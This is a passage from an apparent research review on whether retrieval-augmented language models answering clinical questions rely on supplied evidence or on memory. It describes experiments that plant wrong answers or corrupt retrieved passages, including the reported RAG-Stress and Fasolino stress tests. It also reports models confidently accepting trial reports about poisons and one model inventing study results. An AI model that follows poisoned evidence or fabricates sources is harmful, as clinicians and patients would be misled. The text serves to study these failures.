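Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, ran a random-document control on medical questions. GPT-4o wrote about 8,500 questions from the abstracts of Cochrane Library systematic reviews, which pool the available studies on a clinical question. Each question had the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". The researchers then compared four conditions.

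| Context | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| The abstract behind the question | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Top three PubMed results, without that abstract | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| A random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |

Both models were much more accurate with the correct abstract and about two points less accurate with a random one, a drop within the margin of error. This would be expected if they recognised the random abstract as irrelevant and answered from memory. It is only indirect evidence, though, because two sets of answers can have the same accuracy and differ on many questions. The models also had no real way to abstain, since "no evidence" was a claim about the medical literature, and a model that chose it because the abstract it was given was useless would usually have been marked wrong.

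The PubMed results helped the weaker model more. Xia's ratio, which divides the gain from a context by the gain from ideal evidence, was 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini and only 0.29 for GPT-5. GPT-5 may have relied on its own knowledge rather than on abstracts that were merely related to the question. But its figures with context are extrapolated from 500 questions it had previously answered wrongly, which were presumably harder than average. Rerunning only wrong answers also doesn't show how many right answers a random abstract would have made wrong, so the evidence that irrelevant text is harmless to GPT-5 is weak.

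Smaller models can be much more fragile. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly without documents and added passages from an ordinary, imperfect search. Accuracy fell by 51.2 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 64.0 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Even when the passages contained the answer, their accuracy fell by 41.6 and 57.0 points. Some loss is built into the design because scores that start at 100% can only go down, but that is unlikely to explain drops this large. This matters for finding a reversion point because, if irrelevant text disrupts a model's recall, its answers may never match its closed-book ones, however little evidence is left.

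Replacing evidence with irrelevant content can also help compare training methods. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), this lowered the accuracy of a medical model trained with rewards only for correct final answers by 5.18 percentage points, from 74.56% to 69.38%. A version also rewarded for faithfulness to the evidence lost 16.62 points. *MedAgent-R1* concludes that the first model largely ignores what it retrieves. That is plausible, because its training rewarded correct answers whether they came from the documents or from memory. But Gemini's loss in the oncology experiment was nearly as small, even though Gemini was following the text. Reversing the evidence, as Windisch and colleagues did, would show whether the medical model was ignoring it.

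### Removing one passage at a time

Clinical tools usually retrieve several passages, and swapping the whole set doesn't show which ones mattered. Jain and Vedam's CUE-R method, described earlier, removes, replaces or duplicates one of five passages. Annotators had normally marked that passage as supporting the answer, so the results show the effect of losing an important passage rather than a typical one.

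| Model and questions | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 69% | 48% | 49% | 67% |
| Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 54% | 39% | 37% | 51% |

GPT-5.2 kept more of its accuracy than Qwen-3 8B on the same type of question. It may have remembered more of the answers, or worked more of them out from the other four passages. A closed-book run would help distinguish these explanations, but Jain and Vedam ran one only for Qwen-3 8B. Even that run is hard to compare with the others, because they told the model to answer from its own knowledge instead of only from the supplied context.

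The accuracy figures also group "Unknown" replies with wrong answers. Asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake, the model correctly answered 9,984. With the passage on the county removed, it replied "Unknown" and gave its confidence as 0. A clinical tool should behave this way, but the scoring counted the reply as an error.

Such replies must have been rare, however. Jain and Vedam asked the model for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, then measured how far it was from 1 if the answer was correct or from 0 if it was wrong. For Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA, the average distance rose from 0.42 to 0.64 when the passage was removed. Only 28.5% of the answers were then correct, so the model's mean confidence in its wrong answers must have been at least 0.5. If it was about 90% confident in its correct answers, its mean confidence in the wrong ones was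 around 0.85. So without the passage it needed, the model mostly gave confident wrong answers, even though it had been told to use only the context.

CUE-R also includes a measure of how much the model's behaviour changed:

divergence = 0.5 × (change in the passages listed as used) + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (change in confidence).

The change in the passages is the share of passages listed in either run that appear in only one. Removal produced an average divergence of 0.63, but part of this is automatic, since a model can't list a passage it no longer has. If it listed two passages and then lost one, the divergence would be at least 0.25 even if the answer and the confidence stayed the same. Duplication, which removes nothing, produced an average divergence of only 0.07.

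### Whether models abstain when the support is gone

The experiments so far either ruled out abstention or counted it as an error. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) treats it as the correct response when the evidence is insufficient. It pairs each of 40 questions from SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with four versions of the evidence. For a question about the year of the Sichuan earthquake, the sufficient version has a passage that gives 2008. The noisy version adds unrelated passages about Beyoncé and *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The insufficient version keeps only the unrelated passages, so the model should abstain. The conflicting version has the original passage and an altered one that gives 2010, so the model should report the conflict.

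Deswal tested three models with two prompts. The plain prompt instructed the model to answer with citations and allowed it to abstain or flag a conflict. The other instructed the model to first classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.

| Model and prompt | Abstained when support was removed | Flagged the conflict | Answered despite the conflict | All four versions right |
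|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain | 100% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, classify first | 20% | 90% | 10% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 100% | 70% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, classify first | 90% | 22.5% | 77.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain | 100% | 95% | 5% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, classify first | 100% | 95% | 5% | 87.5% |

With the plain prompt, none of the models answered any of the 40 questions after losing the support, although they could surely have answered some from memory. By contrast, the twelve models that Chen and colleagues tested answered at least 40% of the questions for which they lacked sufficient evidence. The difference probably comes from what remained in the prompt. A passage about Beyoncé is obviously useless for a question about an earthquake, whereas real searches tend to return text on the right subject that lacks the needed fact. The sample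 is also small, and zero answers out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Asking for a classification first made the two small models worse overall, in different ways. Qwen abstained correctly in only 8 of the 40 insufficient cases. In most of the others it reported a conflict that didn't exist, so it wasn't falling back on memory. Llama began answering most of the conflicting versions. An answer of "2008" in that condition is ambiguous, since the model could have remembered the date or read it in the original passage. A hospital that saw only the share of correct answers would have missed all this. Qwen's accuracy on the questions it was supposed to answer was 73.8% with both prompts.

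Evidence that is on topic but incomplete is harder to handle. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied pages that name a family of diseases when the question asks for a specific one. For example, a page may report that the drug lovastatin treats hyperlipidaemia when the expected answer is the inherited form, familial hyperlipidaemia. They took 130 questions whose page named the exact disease and edited each page in two ways. One edit replaced the disease with its family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models chose from five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell".

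| Change from the original page, in percentage points | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease replaced with its family | −21.0 | +9.5 | +11.5 |
| Sentences deleted | −33.3 | +4.4 | +28.9 |

These are averages over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the figures for the deleted sentences are calculated from the differences Rayeed and colleagues report between the two edits. Correct answers fell steadily as the evidence got weaker, but wrong answers were most common in the middle condition, where the family name was still on the page. There, the models abstained 17.4 points less often than with the sentences deleted and gave wrong answers 5.1 points more often. The size of that increase in wrong answers is uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 10.3 points. The drop in abstention is much more certain, and it was larger (27.7 points) in a parallel test on which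 species eat or infect each other.

A model that picks a disease from the right family is using the page to narrow the choice and probably using prior knowledge to make the final pick. In a related test, models that had to choose from a list of diseases in the same family tended to pick the better-studied one, such as ovarian carcinoma instead of a rare ovarian tumour. Such an answer depends partly on the evidence and is not simply the model's closed-book answer. Similarly, if a guideline recommends a lower dose in severe kidney disease but gives no number, the tool might fill in 250 mg from memory.

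The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without options, no model named an exact disease from a page that gave only the family. Depending on the model, 17.5 to 45.0% of the answers gave only the family, which is vague but faithful to the page.

### Truncated evidence and models without a memory for names

One way to study reversion is to train a model that has few memorised facts to revert to. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places, organisations and products in their training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A model trained on this text can learn grammar and reasoning, but it rarely sees a fact attached to a name. For each such model, they trained a matching model on the original text. In the main 1.7-billion-parameter pair, the model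 trained on the original text averaged 34.1% closed-book accuracy on two tests of factual recall, while the model trained with placeholders averaged 2.9%.

The researchers then degraded the evidence. In one condition they gave the models only the beginning of the retrieved text, and in another they inserted irrelevant or misleading sentences.

| Model | Full evidence | Truncated | With added sentences | Abstention rate |
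|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 14% |
| Trained without names | 92.0 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 23% |

Truncation lowered the ordinary model's score by 8.9 points and that of the model trained without names by 5.9. Cohen and colleagues take the smaller drop as a sign that the second model relies more on its evidence and is less prone to use false associations. *MedAgent-R1* instead treats a large drop as proof that a model depends on its evidence. Neither inference is safe without more information, because a model that depends entirely on the text should lose many points when truncation removes relevant text but none when it removes only padding.

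The nameless model's score suggests that much of the padding explanation applies here. The model could hardly have recalled the missing facts, so if it still scored 86.1, most of the answers were probably in the remaining text. The ordinary model's larger loss is rather odd, because it had the same text and a memory as well. It may have filled gaps with wrong facts where the nameless model abstained. The results can't settle this because they include only one abstention rate per model, with no breakdown by condition, and don't give the length of the cut. If the scoring left out abstentions, a model that skipped more of the hard questions would have looked more robust than it was.

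These small models had at most 20 billion tokens of training text, a tiny amount by commercial standards, and the researchers fine-tuned them on each task. The idea may be more useful for measurement than as a product. A model with almost no factual memory could be used to estimate how much of the answer remains in the evidence at each degradation level, which would make an ordinary model's losses much easier to interpret.

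### Repeated facts and missing steps

Removal tests can miss dependence if the same fact appears twice. Jain and Vedam saw this in the questions that failed only when both supporting passages were removed. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such repetition is in long documents with charts and tables, where the text often repeats a figure from a chart. In a test sample from one standard question set, 19.5% of questions had a full copy of a required fact outside the place the annotators had marked. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had them. In a second set, where each question comes with 15 retrieved passages and images, 52% of questions had at least two items that supported the same fact.

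Yuan and colleagues then took questions that four models had answered correctly from pages containing a copy of the marked evidence, and masked the marked place. Between 76 and 94% of the answers stayed correct, which could easily be mistaken for answering from memory. When they masked every known copy as well, 20 to 53% stayed correct. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, went from 94% with the single mask to 53% with all known copies masked. Across the models, 41 to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct under the single mask but failed when all known copies were masked. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers had chosen the questions because copies existed.

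Answers that stayed correct under every mask did not necessarily come from memory. In a comparison group of facts that were supposed to appear only once, GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 19 questions correctly after masking, but for 14 of them the fact was still visible elsewhere on the pages, for instance in a figure. Yuan and colleagues also point out that masking can't identify which copy a model read. If two passages give the same dose, masking can show that the answer depends on the dose being in the prompt, but not that the model took it from the passage it cites.

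When either of two passages is enough for a correct answer, one-at-a-time removal gives both a score of zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. Each of the two passages comes before the other in half of the orders, where adding it makes the answer correct, so each gets a score of one half. Shapley values take a lot of computation. Sixteen passages have 65,536 possible subsets, so in practice researchers test a random sample of them. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses these values to shorten prompts, compares them with one-at-a-time removal and finds removal faster but less robust when duplicates remain.

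A simpler solution is to find all the copies and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for the copies, and masking those it found had 78% of the effect of masking the annotated copies, although it found only about 55% of the pages that contained one. Filtering out duplicates before they reach the model being tested would also help the tester, but it might not help the tool. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) notes that repetition may reinforce a correct short answer.

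Medical abstracts repeat their main result in the conclusions by design, so Windisch and colleagues had to edit both the results and the conclusions of all 250 abstracts to reverse the outcomes. If someone deleted those abstracts one sentence at a time from the end, accuracy would probably stay high after the conclusions were gone, then fall when the main result was deleted.

The published figures can't show such a drop, because the experiment went from the whole abstract to no abstract in one step. The models' answers could have started to match their title-only answers after losing one sentence or ten. EviScope and the Cochrane experiment also compare only complete support with none. Locating a reversion point would require many intermediate versions of each text. The disease-family results suggest that these versions are worth testing, since the models gave more wrong answers at the intermediate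 level than at either extreme.

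## Experiments that alter or contradict evidence

When a model can give a guideline's dose from memory, removing the page may leave its answer unchanged, as the oncology experiment illustrated. Changing the dose on the page from 250 to 125 mg shows whether the answer comes from the page or from memory.

If a page is edited to change a dose from 250 mg to 125 mg, an answer of 125 mg almost certainly came from the page, because nothing in the model's training would suggest that number. An answer of 250 mg is harder to interpret. The model may have answered from memory, but it may also have missed the edited sentence, found the original dose in another passage, or processed the edit and treated it as a mistake. This last explanation is more likely when the edit is larger, because a dose of 5 mg looks more like a mistake than 125 mg does.

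### Edits of increasing size

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou varied the size of the edit. They collected nearly 1,300 questions, each with a document containing the answer. Of these, 249 were about drug doses and came from UpToDate, a reference website for clinicians. The rest covered news, sports records, dates, names and places. The researchers recorded each model's answer without the document, then replaced the answer in the document with a series of wrong ones. They multiplied doses and other quantities by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They distorted names to three degrees, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

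The table shows what the models did when their closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong.

| Model | Followed the document | Kept its own answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |

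When the document was right and the closed-book answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer only 4 to 7% of the time.

All six models followed the document less as the value it gave moved further from the answer they gave without it. At the same degree of distortion, Claude Opus followed wrong documents about 30% less than GPT-4o did. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its answer without the document, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

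These two tendencies are sensible when either source could be wrong, but they are poorly suited to medicine. Halving a dose is a fairly small change by the standards of this experiment, so a model would probably follow a guideline that did so. The model is most likely to keep the old dose when its training data covered the drug well and the revision is large, which is also when failing to update would do the most harm.

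Adding documents also weakened the effect of the edit. When Wu and colleagues put four similar documents beside the altered one, GPT-4o followed the wrong value 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%, and kept its own answer 53.5% of the time instead of 35.5%. The added documents were unedited and some may have contained the true value, so this change is not clear evidence of reversion. Claude Opus kept its own right answers about as often as before but followed correct documents less often, in 77.8% of cases instead of 90.1%.

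Those models are more than two years old, but Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-5.2 in *Task Matters*. They asked each model about each fact in several wordings and kept only the questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. They then showed it a passage that agreed with its answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an absurd one. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute the grooves to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

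When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was absurd. The 33.7% figure may overstate how easily the model is misled, because the plausible passages came from real sources that support a different answer, and changing its answer in response can be reasonable.

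Sun and colleagues also gave the opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was then about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones, the largest such gap among the six models they tested. Its prior knowledge still affected its answers despite the instruction. Smaller models were more likely to abandon their own answers when the passage gave reasons. Mistral-7B kept its answer 18.4% of the time when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 6.4% of the time when the passage also explained why the answer was wrong. Clinical guidelines usually give reasons, so models may follow them more often than the bare edited sentences used in most experiments.

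### Corrupting more of the passages

A researcher can also keep the type of edit fixed and alter more of the retrieved passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to run on a small computer. The system retrieved three passages for each question, mostly sentences from a public fact-checking collection. A program then tried to corrupt up to three passages by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation.

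A run counts as "fooled" if the model answered correctly with the original passages but not with the altered ones. The other percentages in the table cover all runs, including those where the model answered incorrectly with the original passages.

| Passages actually altered | Runs | Fooled | Repeated an altered value | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
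| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The fooled rate rises steadily, but its name is misleading because it also counts runs in which the model stops answering. With all three passages altered, the model abstained in 62.9% of runs and repeated an altered value in only 15.2%. An abstention doesn't prove that the model rejected the false text, because these two groups overlap. Of the answers that repeated an altered value, 57.6% also declined to commit, typically by quoting the false value and then calling the context insufficient.

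The first column counts the alterations actually made, which were often fewer than requested because many passages contained no number to change or no name the program recognised. When Fasolino requested three corrupted passages, the program altered all three in 37% of runs with negations, 29% with names and only 6% with numbers. On average, it altered between 1.3 and 1.9 passages. A dependence curve plotted against the requested number would have made the model look much less sensitive to corruption than it was.

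An earlier version of the study used a formula that always corrupted at least one passage, so the supposedly clean baseline contained a false passage. Fasolino reran the experiment and withdrew several claims, including a ranking of the three kinds of corruption.

Even the corrected curve doesn't follow one fixed set of questions, because some questions had more editable passages than others. The model abstained 31.3% of the time in the row with no alterations, but only 12.2% of the time in separate runs that gave clean passages for every question. Evidently, it was already more likely to abstain on the questions with nothing to edit. The experiment also used only 37 distinct questions, and the interval around the 72.0% runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

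The control runs are more informative about reversion. Given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly and never abstained. When Fasolino gave it three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from the context or say "Not enough information", it abstained in all 147 runs.

A system that abstains when its evidence is irrelevant does not revert to its closed-book answers in that case. Its answers without useful evidence never match its closed-book answers, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. Its dependence curve ends in abstention, which can lower accuracy. With normal retrieval, the model got 77.6% right, about six points fewer than with no documents. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered correctly from memory but abstained when the search missed the relevant passage.

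Other systems may not behave the same way, since the models that Chen and colleagues tested often answered without sufficient evidence despite a similar instruction. As in EviScope, the passages here were obviously irrelevant. Fasolino goes further and concludes that the model had no knowledge of its own that competed with the corrupted evidence. However, 28% of the initially correct answers stayed correct when all three passages had been altered. Some of the edits may have left the relevant fact unchanged, but the model may also have drawn some of the answers from its own knowledge.

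### How instructions change reversion

*RAG-Stress* counts how often a model gives up a correct closed-book answer for a planted wrong one. To test the effect of instructions, it ran each of fifteen systems under two different ones. The strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the "primary source of truth", even if they appeared mistaken. The permissive one told the model to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

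On three sets of general-knowledge questions, the strict instruction raised the average rate at which models adopted the planted answer by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. The increase is unsurprising, since the models were following the instruction. The effect was similar in size on 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese medical exam questions.

| System | English, strict | English, permissive | Chinese, strict | Chinese, permissive |
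|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 8.2% | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| Average of seven large models | 24.0% | 11.1% | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| Average of four small open models | 40.3% | 23.4% | 44.9% | 26.7% |
| Average of four search agents | 49.9% | 40.1% | 51.1% | 41.8% |

The seven large models include GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The search agents are models that learned to look things up through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. These agents adopted the planted answer most often and responded least to the permissive instruction. Training a model to search may teach it to rely on what it finds, but the search agents differ from the other models in too many ways to be sure.

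Even under the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer to only about a fifth of the English questions, while the models in the oncology experiment almost always followed the reversed abstracts. Prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference. *RAG-Stress* keeps only questions the model can already answer, and exam questions contain many clues besides the edited sentence. Most cancer trials are much less familiar to a model, and a reversed abstract states its result plainly.

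The position of the planted answer also mattered. Under the strict instruction, the fifteen systems on average adopted it most often when it came at the end of the passage (35.0 to 41.3%, depending on the question set), followed by the beginning (29.3 to 35.8%) and the middle (26.9 to 32.8%). A closer check of two models confirmed only part of this order. Under the strict instruction, their adoption rates were 10.9 and 9.6 points higher at the end than in the middle, but the difference between the beginning and the middle could have been chance. Under the permissive instruction, there were no clear differences between positions.

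A strict instruction might still be worthwhile if it helped models correct their own mistakes. *RAG-Stress* tests this with two small models on 500 trivia questions, giving each model accurate documents for the questions it had answered incorrectly from memory.

| Model | Adopted a planted wrong answer: permissive / strict | Corrected its own wrong answer: permissive / strict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.5% / 64.5% | 72.4% / 70.4% |
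| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% / 63.8% | 72.9% / 73.0% |

The strict instruction clearly increased the harm and did not detectably improve correction. This is a good argument against using it for trivia, but a weaker one for clinical guidelines. A model's wrong answer to a trivia question is often a guess that evidence easily changes. An outdated dose, however, may have appeared in thousands of training documents, so the model may treat it as a well-known fact. The permissive instruction would then favor the old dose over the new guideline. Testing this would require questions that the model answers confidently with outdated information.

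Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 followed documents less when the prompt allowed it to use its judgment than when the prompt was strict. With the looser prompt, its use of the documents also fell faster as its confidence in its own answer rose, so the choice of prompt mattered most when the model was already confident.

More forceful wording does not reliably help. Sun and colleagues compared a mild request to use the specified source with an order that the model "MUST strictly and exclusively" use it. With the stronger wording, Mistral-7B's average score across their tasks rose from 45.7% to 49.5%, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2% to 30.8%. Paraphrasing the instructions made less difference in *RAG-Stress*, where two rewordings left gaps of 7.8 to 11.6 points in the two models tested.

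A reversion point therefore describes a model together with its instructions. If a hospital changes one sentence of a tool's prompt, an earlier measurement may no longer apply, even if the model and the library stay the same.

### Real documents that disagree

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) uses existing documents instead of edited ones. Edited documents are convenient, but real misinformation is rarely a correct page with one wrong number. The dataset contains 920 pairs of documents that give opposite answers to 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. The documents average 2,347 words. Experts verified the correct answer to each question against scientific evidence.

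Each model answered without documents, with the correct document, with the incorrect one, and with both in either order. Every prompt with a document included an instruction to answer from it. The table shows the share of medically correct answers.

| Model | No document | Correct | Incorrect | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
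| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |

The correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so the closed-book scores are only slightly better than those of a model that always says no. The difference between the correct and incorrect columns is more useful, because only the document changes. For GPT-4o the difference is 33 points, so swapping the document changed the answer in at least 33% of cases. GPT-4o's scores in the two columns also imply that it gave the right answer whichever document it was given in at least 62% of cases.

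GPT-4o relied on its evidence much less than the oncology models did, although the prompt told it to use the document. One likely reason is that it fell back on prior knowledge. Another is that a long web page with a wrong conclusion may still contain accurate information, which a careful reader could use to reach the right answer. This is much harder to do with an edited abstract.

GPT-4o scored 13.4 points higher when the correct document came first. Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B also did better in that order, but Meditron3-8B scored about the same in both orders, and a one-billion-parameter biomedical model did better with the correct document last. In *RAG-Stress*, text at the end of a passage had the most influence. These results don't support a general rule about position, so testers should vary it.

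The two Meditron models are versions of Llama and Qwen with additional medical training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training helps models use correct documents and resist incorrect ones. The table supports the claim about correct documents for both models, but supports the claim about incorrect ones only for Meditron3-8B. Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B was misled more often than the ordinary Qwen model.

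### Whether following dangerous evidence is a fault

Researchers disagree about whether a model should follow altered or incorrect evidence. Windisch and colleagues counted an answer that followed a reversed abstract as a success, because it showed that the model had read the text. *HealthContradict* counts an answer that follows a wrong document as an error, and *ClashEval* calls this behaviour "context bias". The disagreement is greatest when the evidence is dangerous.

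Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, built a test called MedCounterFact from 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with a treatment compared with another, and comes with reports of the relevant trials. Throughout the question and the reports, the researchers replaced the treatment with a nonsense word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. They left the trial results unchanged.

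The nine models tested included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. They could answer "uncertain", and without the trial reports they did so more often for the strange treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answers as for the original treatment. Telling them to be sceptical of implausible claims helped only slightly. No model's use of "uncertain" rose by more than 13 percentage points on average compared with the original treatments. The researchers found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers.

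The models' written reasoning rarely flagged a problem. With trial reports about toxic substances, up to 80% of responses gave no sign that anything was wrong. Others tried to make sense of the text, including one that suggested "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material. Exceptions included a response that questioned an article's reliability because cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment.

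Mo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell everyday objects from medical treatments using Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations. When the model read a trial report altered so that the treatment was a "toaster", the classifier consistently labelled the toaster a treatment after about six mentions. This did not happen when they inserted the word into random sentences from other trials. The model seems to have inferred the word's role from the report, as a person does when learning the name of a new drug.

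The results are harder to condemn because the questions are about what the studies found, and a model can accurately report that patients in the "heroin" group did better without recommending heroin. Accepting "blirbex" is even desirable, since new drugs often have names that look like nonsense, and a tool that rejected every unfamiliar name would fail on the newest treatments. Mo and colleagues say explicitly that they are not prescribing how models should respond to all such evidence. They are concerned that the models treated mustard gas and a nonsense word in much the same way, giving confident answers that included no warning.

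The main argument for following the documents is that a model often can't distinguish an error from a revision. Both contradict what it learned, and a model that resists a mistaken 125 mg may also resist a correct change from 500 to 250 mg. Errors that come from documents are also easier to fix, because someone can find the page and correct it. But a model needs no recent knowledge to recognise that mustard gas is not a medicine, and a doctor who read a trial that presented it as one would question it. Wu and colleagues point to Google's search summaries, which advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, apparently because the system retrieved erroneous or satirical pages.

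Much of this disagreement depends on whether the documents or the model's memory is more often right when they conflict. A model using a hospital's own library of current guidelines should usually follow the documents, because staff have checked them and the model's memory may be years old. On the open web, a model that follows every page will repeat a lot of bad advice, so a strict instruction to follow the documents could be safe in the hospital's tool but dangerous in a web search tool.

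A model could report what the document says and warn that it conflicts with other knowledge, rather than choosing between them. The evidence so far is discouraging, though most of it comes from small models. Sun and colleagues told models to combine a contradictory passage with their own knowledge and list every correct answer. When the contradictions were plausible, four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters listed exactly the two expected answers in at most 0.5% of cases. Mo and colleagues tried having a second model flag implausible evidence and, separately, showing the model its own closed-book answer. Each method made two small models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to accept the evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better in EviScope, but both conflicting statements were in the prompt.

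Relying on prior knowledge would not always have been safer, either. GPT-5-mini was asked, without any trial reports, whether the nerve agent sarin improved patients' health more than support for managing their own illness did. It replied that the two were equally good and described study results it had not been given.

Absurd edits are a poor way to measure how much a model depends on the evidence it is given. A model that rejects a bowling ball as a medical treatment may still copy every plausible dose from a guideline. An edit about as large as a real revision, such as halving a dose, is a better test of whether a tool's answers would change when the guideline changes.

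## Signals read from a single answer

Several methods score each answer as the model produces it, because clinicians need a warning about the answer on the screen. Editing a guideline and asking again works in an experiment, where someone has prepared the edit in advance, but clinicians ask questions that nobody has prepared for.

Some methods need only the text of the answer and the documents. Others need the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token, or its activations (the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next). A hospital that buys a commercial tool usually sees only the text.

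Researchers usually rate such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all pairs of one bad and one good answer in which the bad answer gets the stronger warning. Ties count as half. Suppose two bad answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. Below 0.5, the good answers tend to get the stronger warnings. The AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how common bad answers are, so it can't show what share of alarms would be false.

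Most of the studies below count an answer as bad if it contains a hallucination, which is something the supplied documents contradict or do not support. An answer the model recalls from memory still counts as good if it agrees with the documents, so a high AUROC is only indirect evidence that a score detects reversion.

### LUMINA

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) includes a random-document control in each answer's score. It runs the model's finished answer back through the model twice, once with the retrieved documents in the prompt and once with documents that belong to another question, and records the next-token probabilities at each position in the answer. If the retrieved documents mattered, the two sets of probabilities should differ.

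They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes into account how similar the tokens are:

distance = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u, v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u, v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u, v).

Here P and Q are the probabilities under the retrieved and random documents, and each sum runs over all pairs of tokens *u* and *v*. To save time, the researchers use only the 100 most probable tokens. The similarity k(u, v) is ½(1 + cosine), where cosine is the cosine similarity between the two tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model.

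In an invented example, the model gives "250" a probability of 90% and "500" a probability of 10% when it sees the guideline. When it sees random documents instead, the probabilities are 30% and 70%. The total variation distance is 0.60 whatever the tokens mean. The discrepancy is 0.36 if the embeddings of "250" and "500" are unrelated (a cosine of 0), but only 0.07 if they are similar (a cosine of 0.8). Numbers probably have fairly similar embeddings, so the discrepancy may be rather insensitive to a changed dose.

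Both runs also contain the answer's earlier words. If the answer begins "the usual dose is 500 mg, and half of that is", the model can predict "250" without the guideline, so the distance at that token would be small even if the decision to halve the dose came from the guideline.

The other half of LUMINA is meant to measure the use of internal knowledge. A technique called the logit lens converts the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. Yeh and colleagues calculate

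rate = [ Σ l × (1 − min(p_l / p, 1)) ] / [ Σ l / H_l ],

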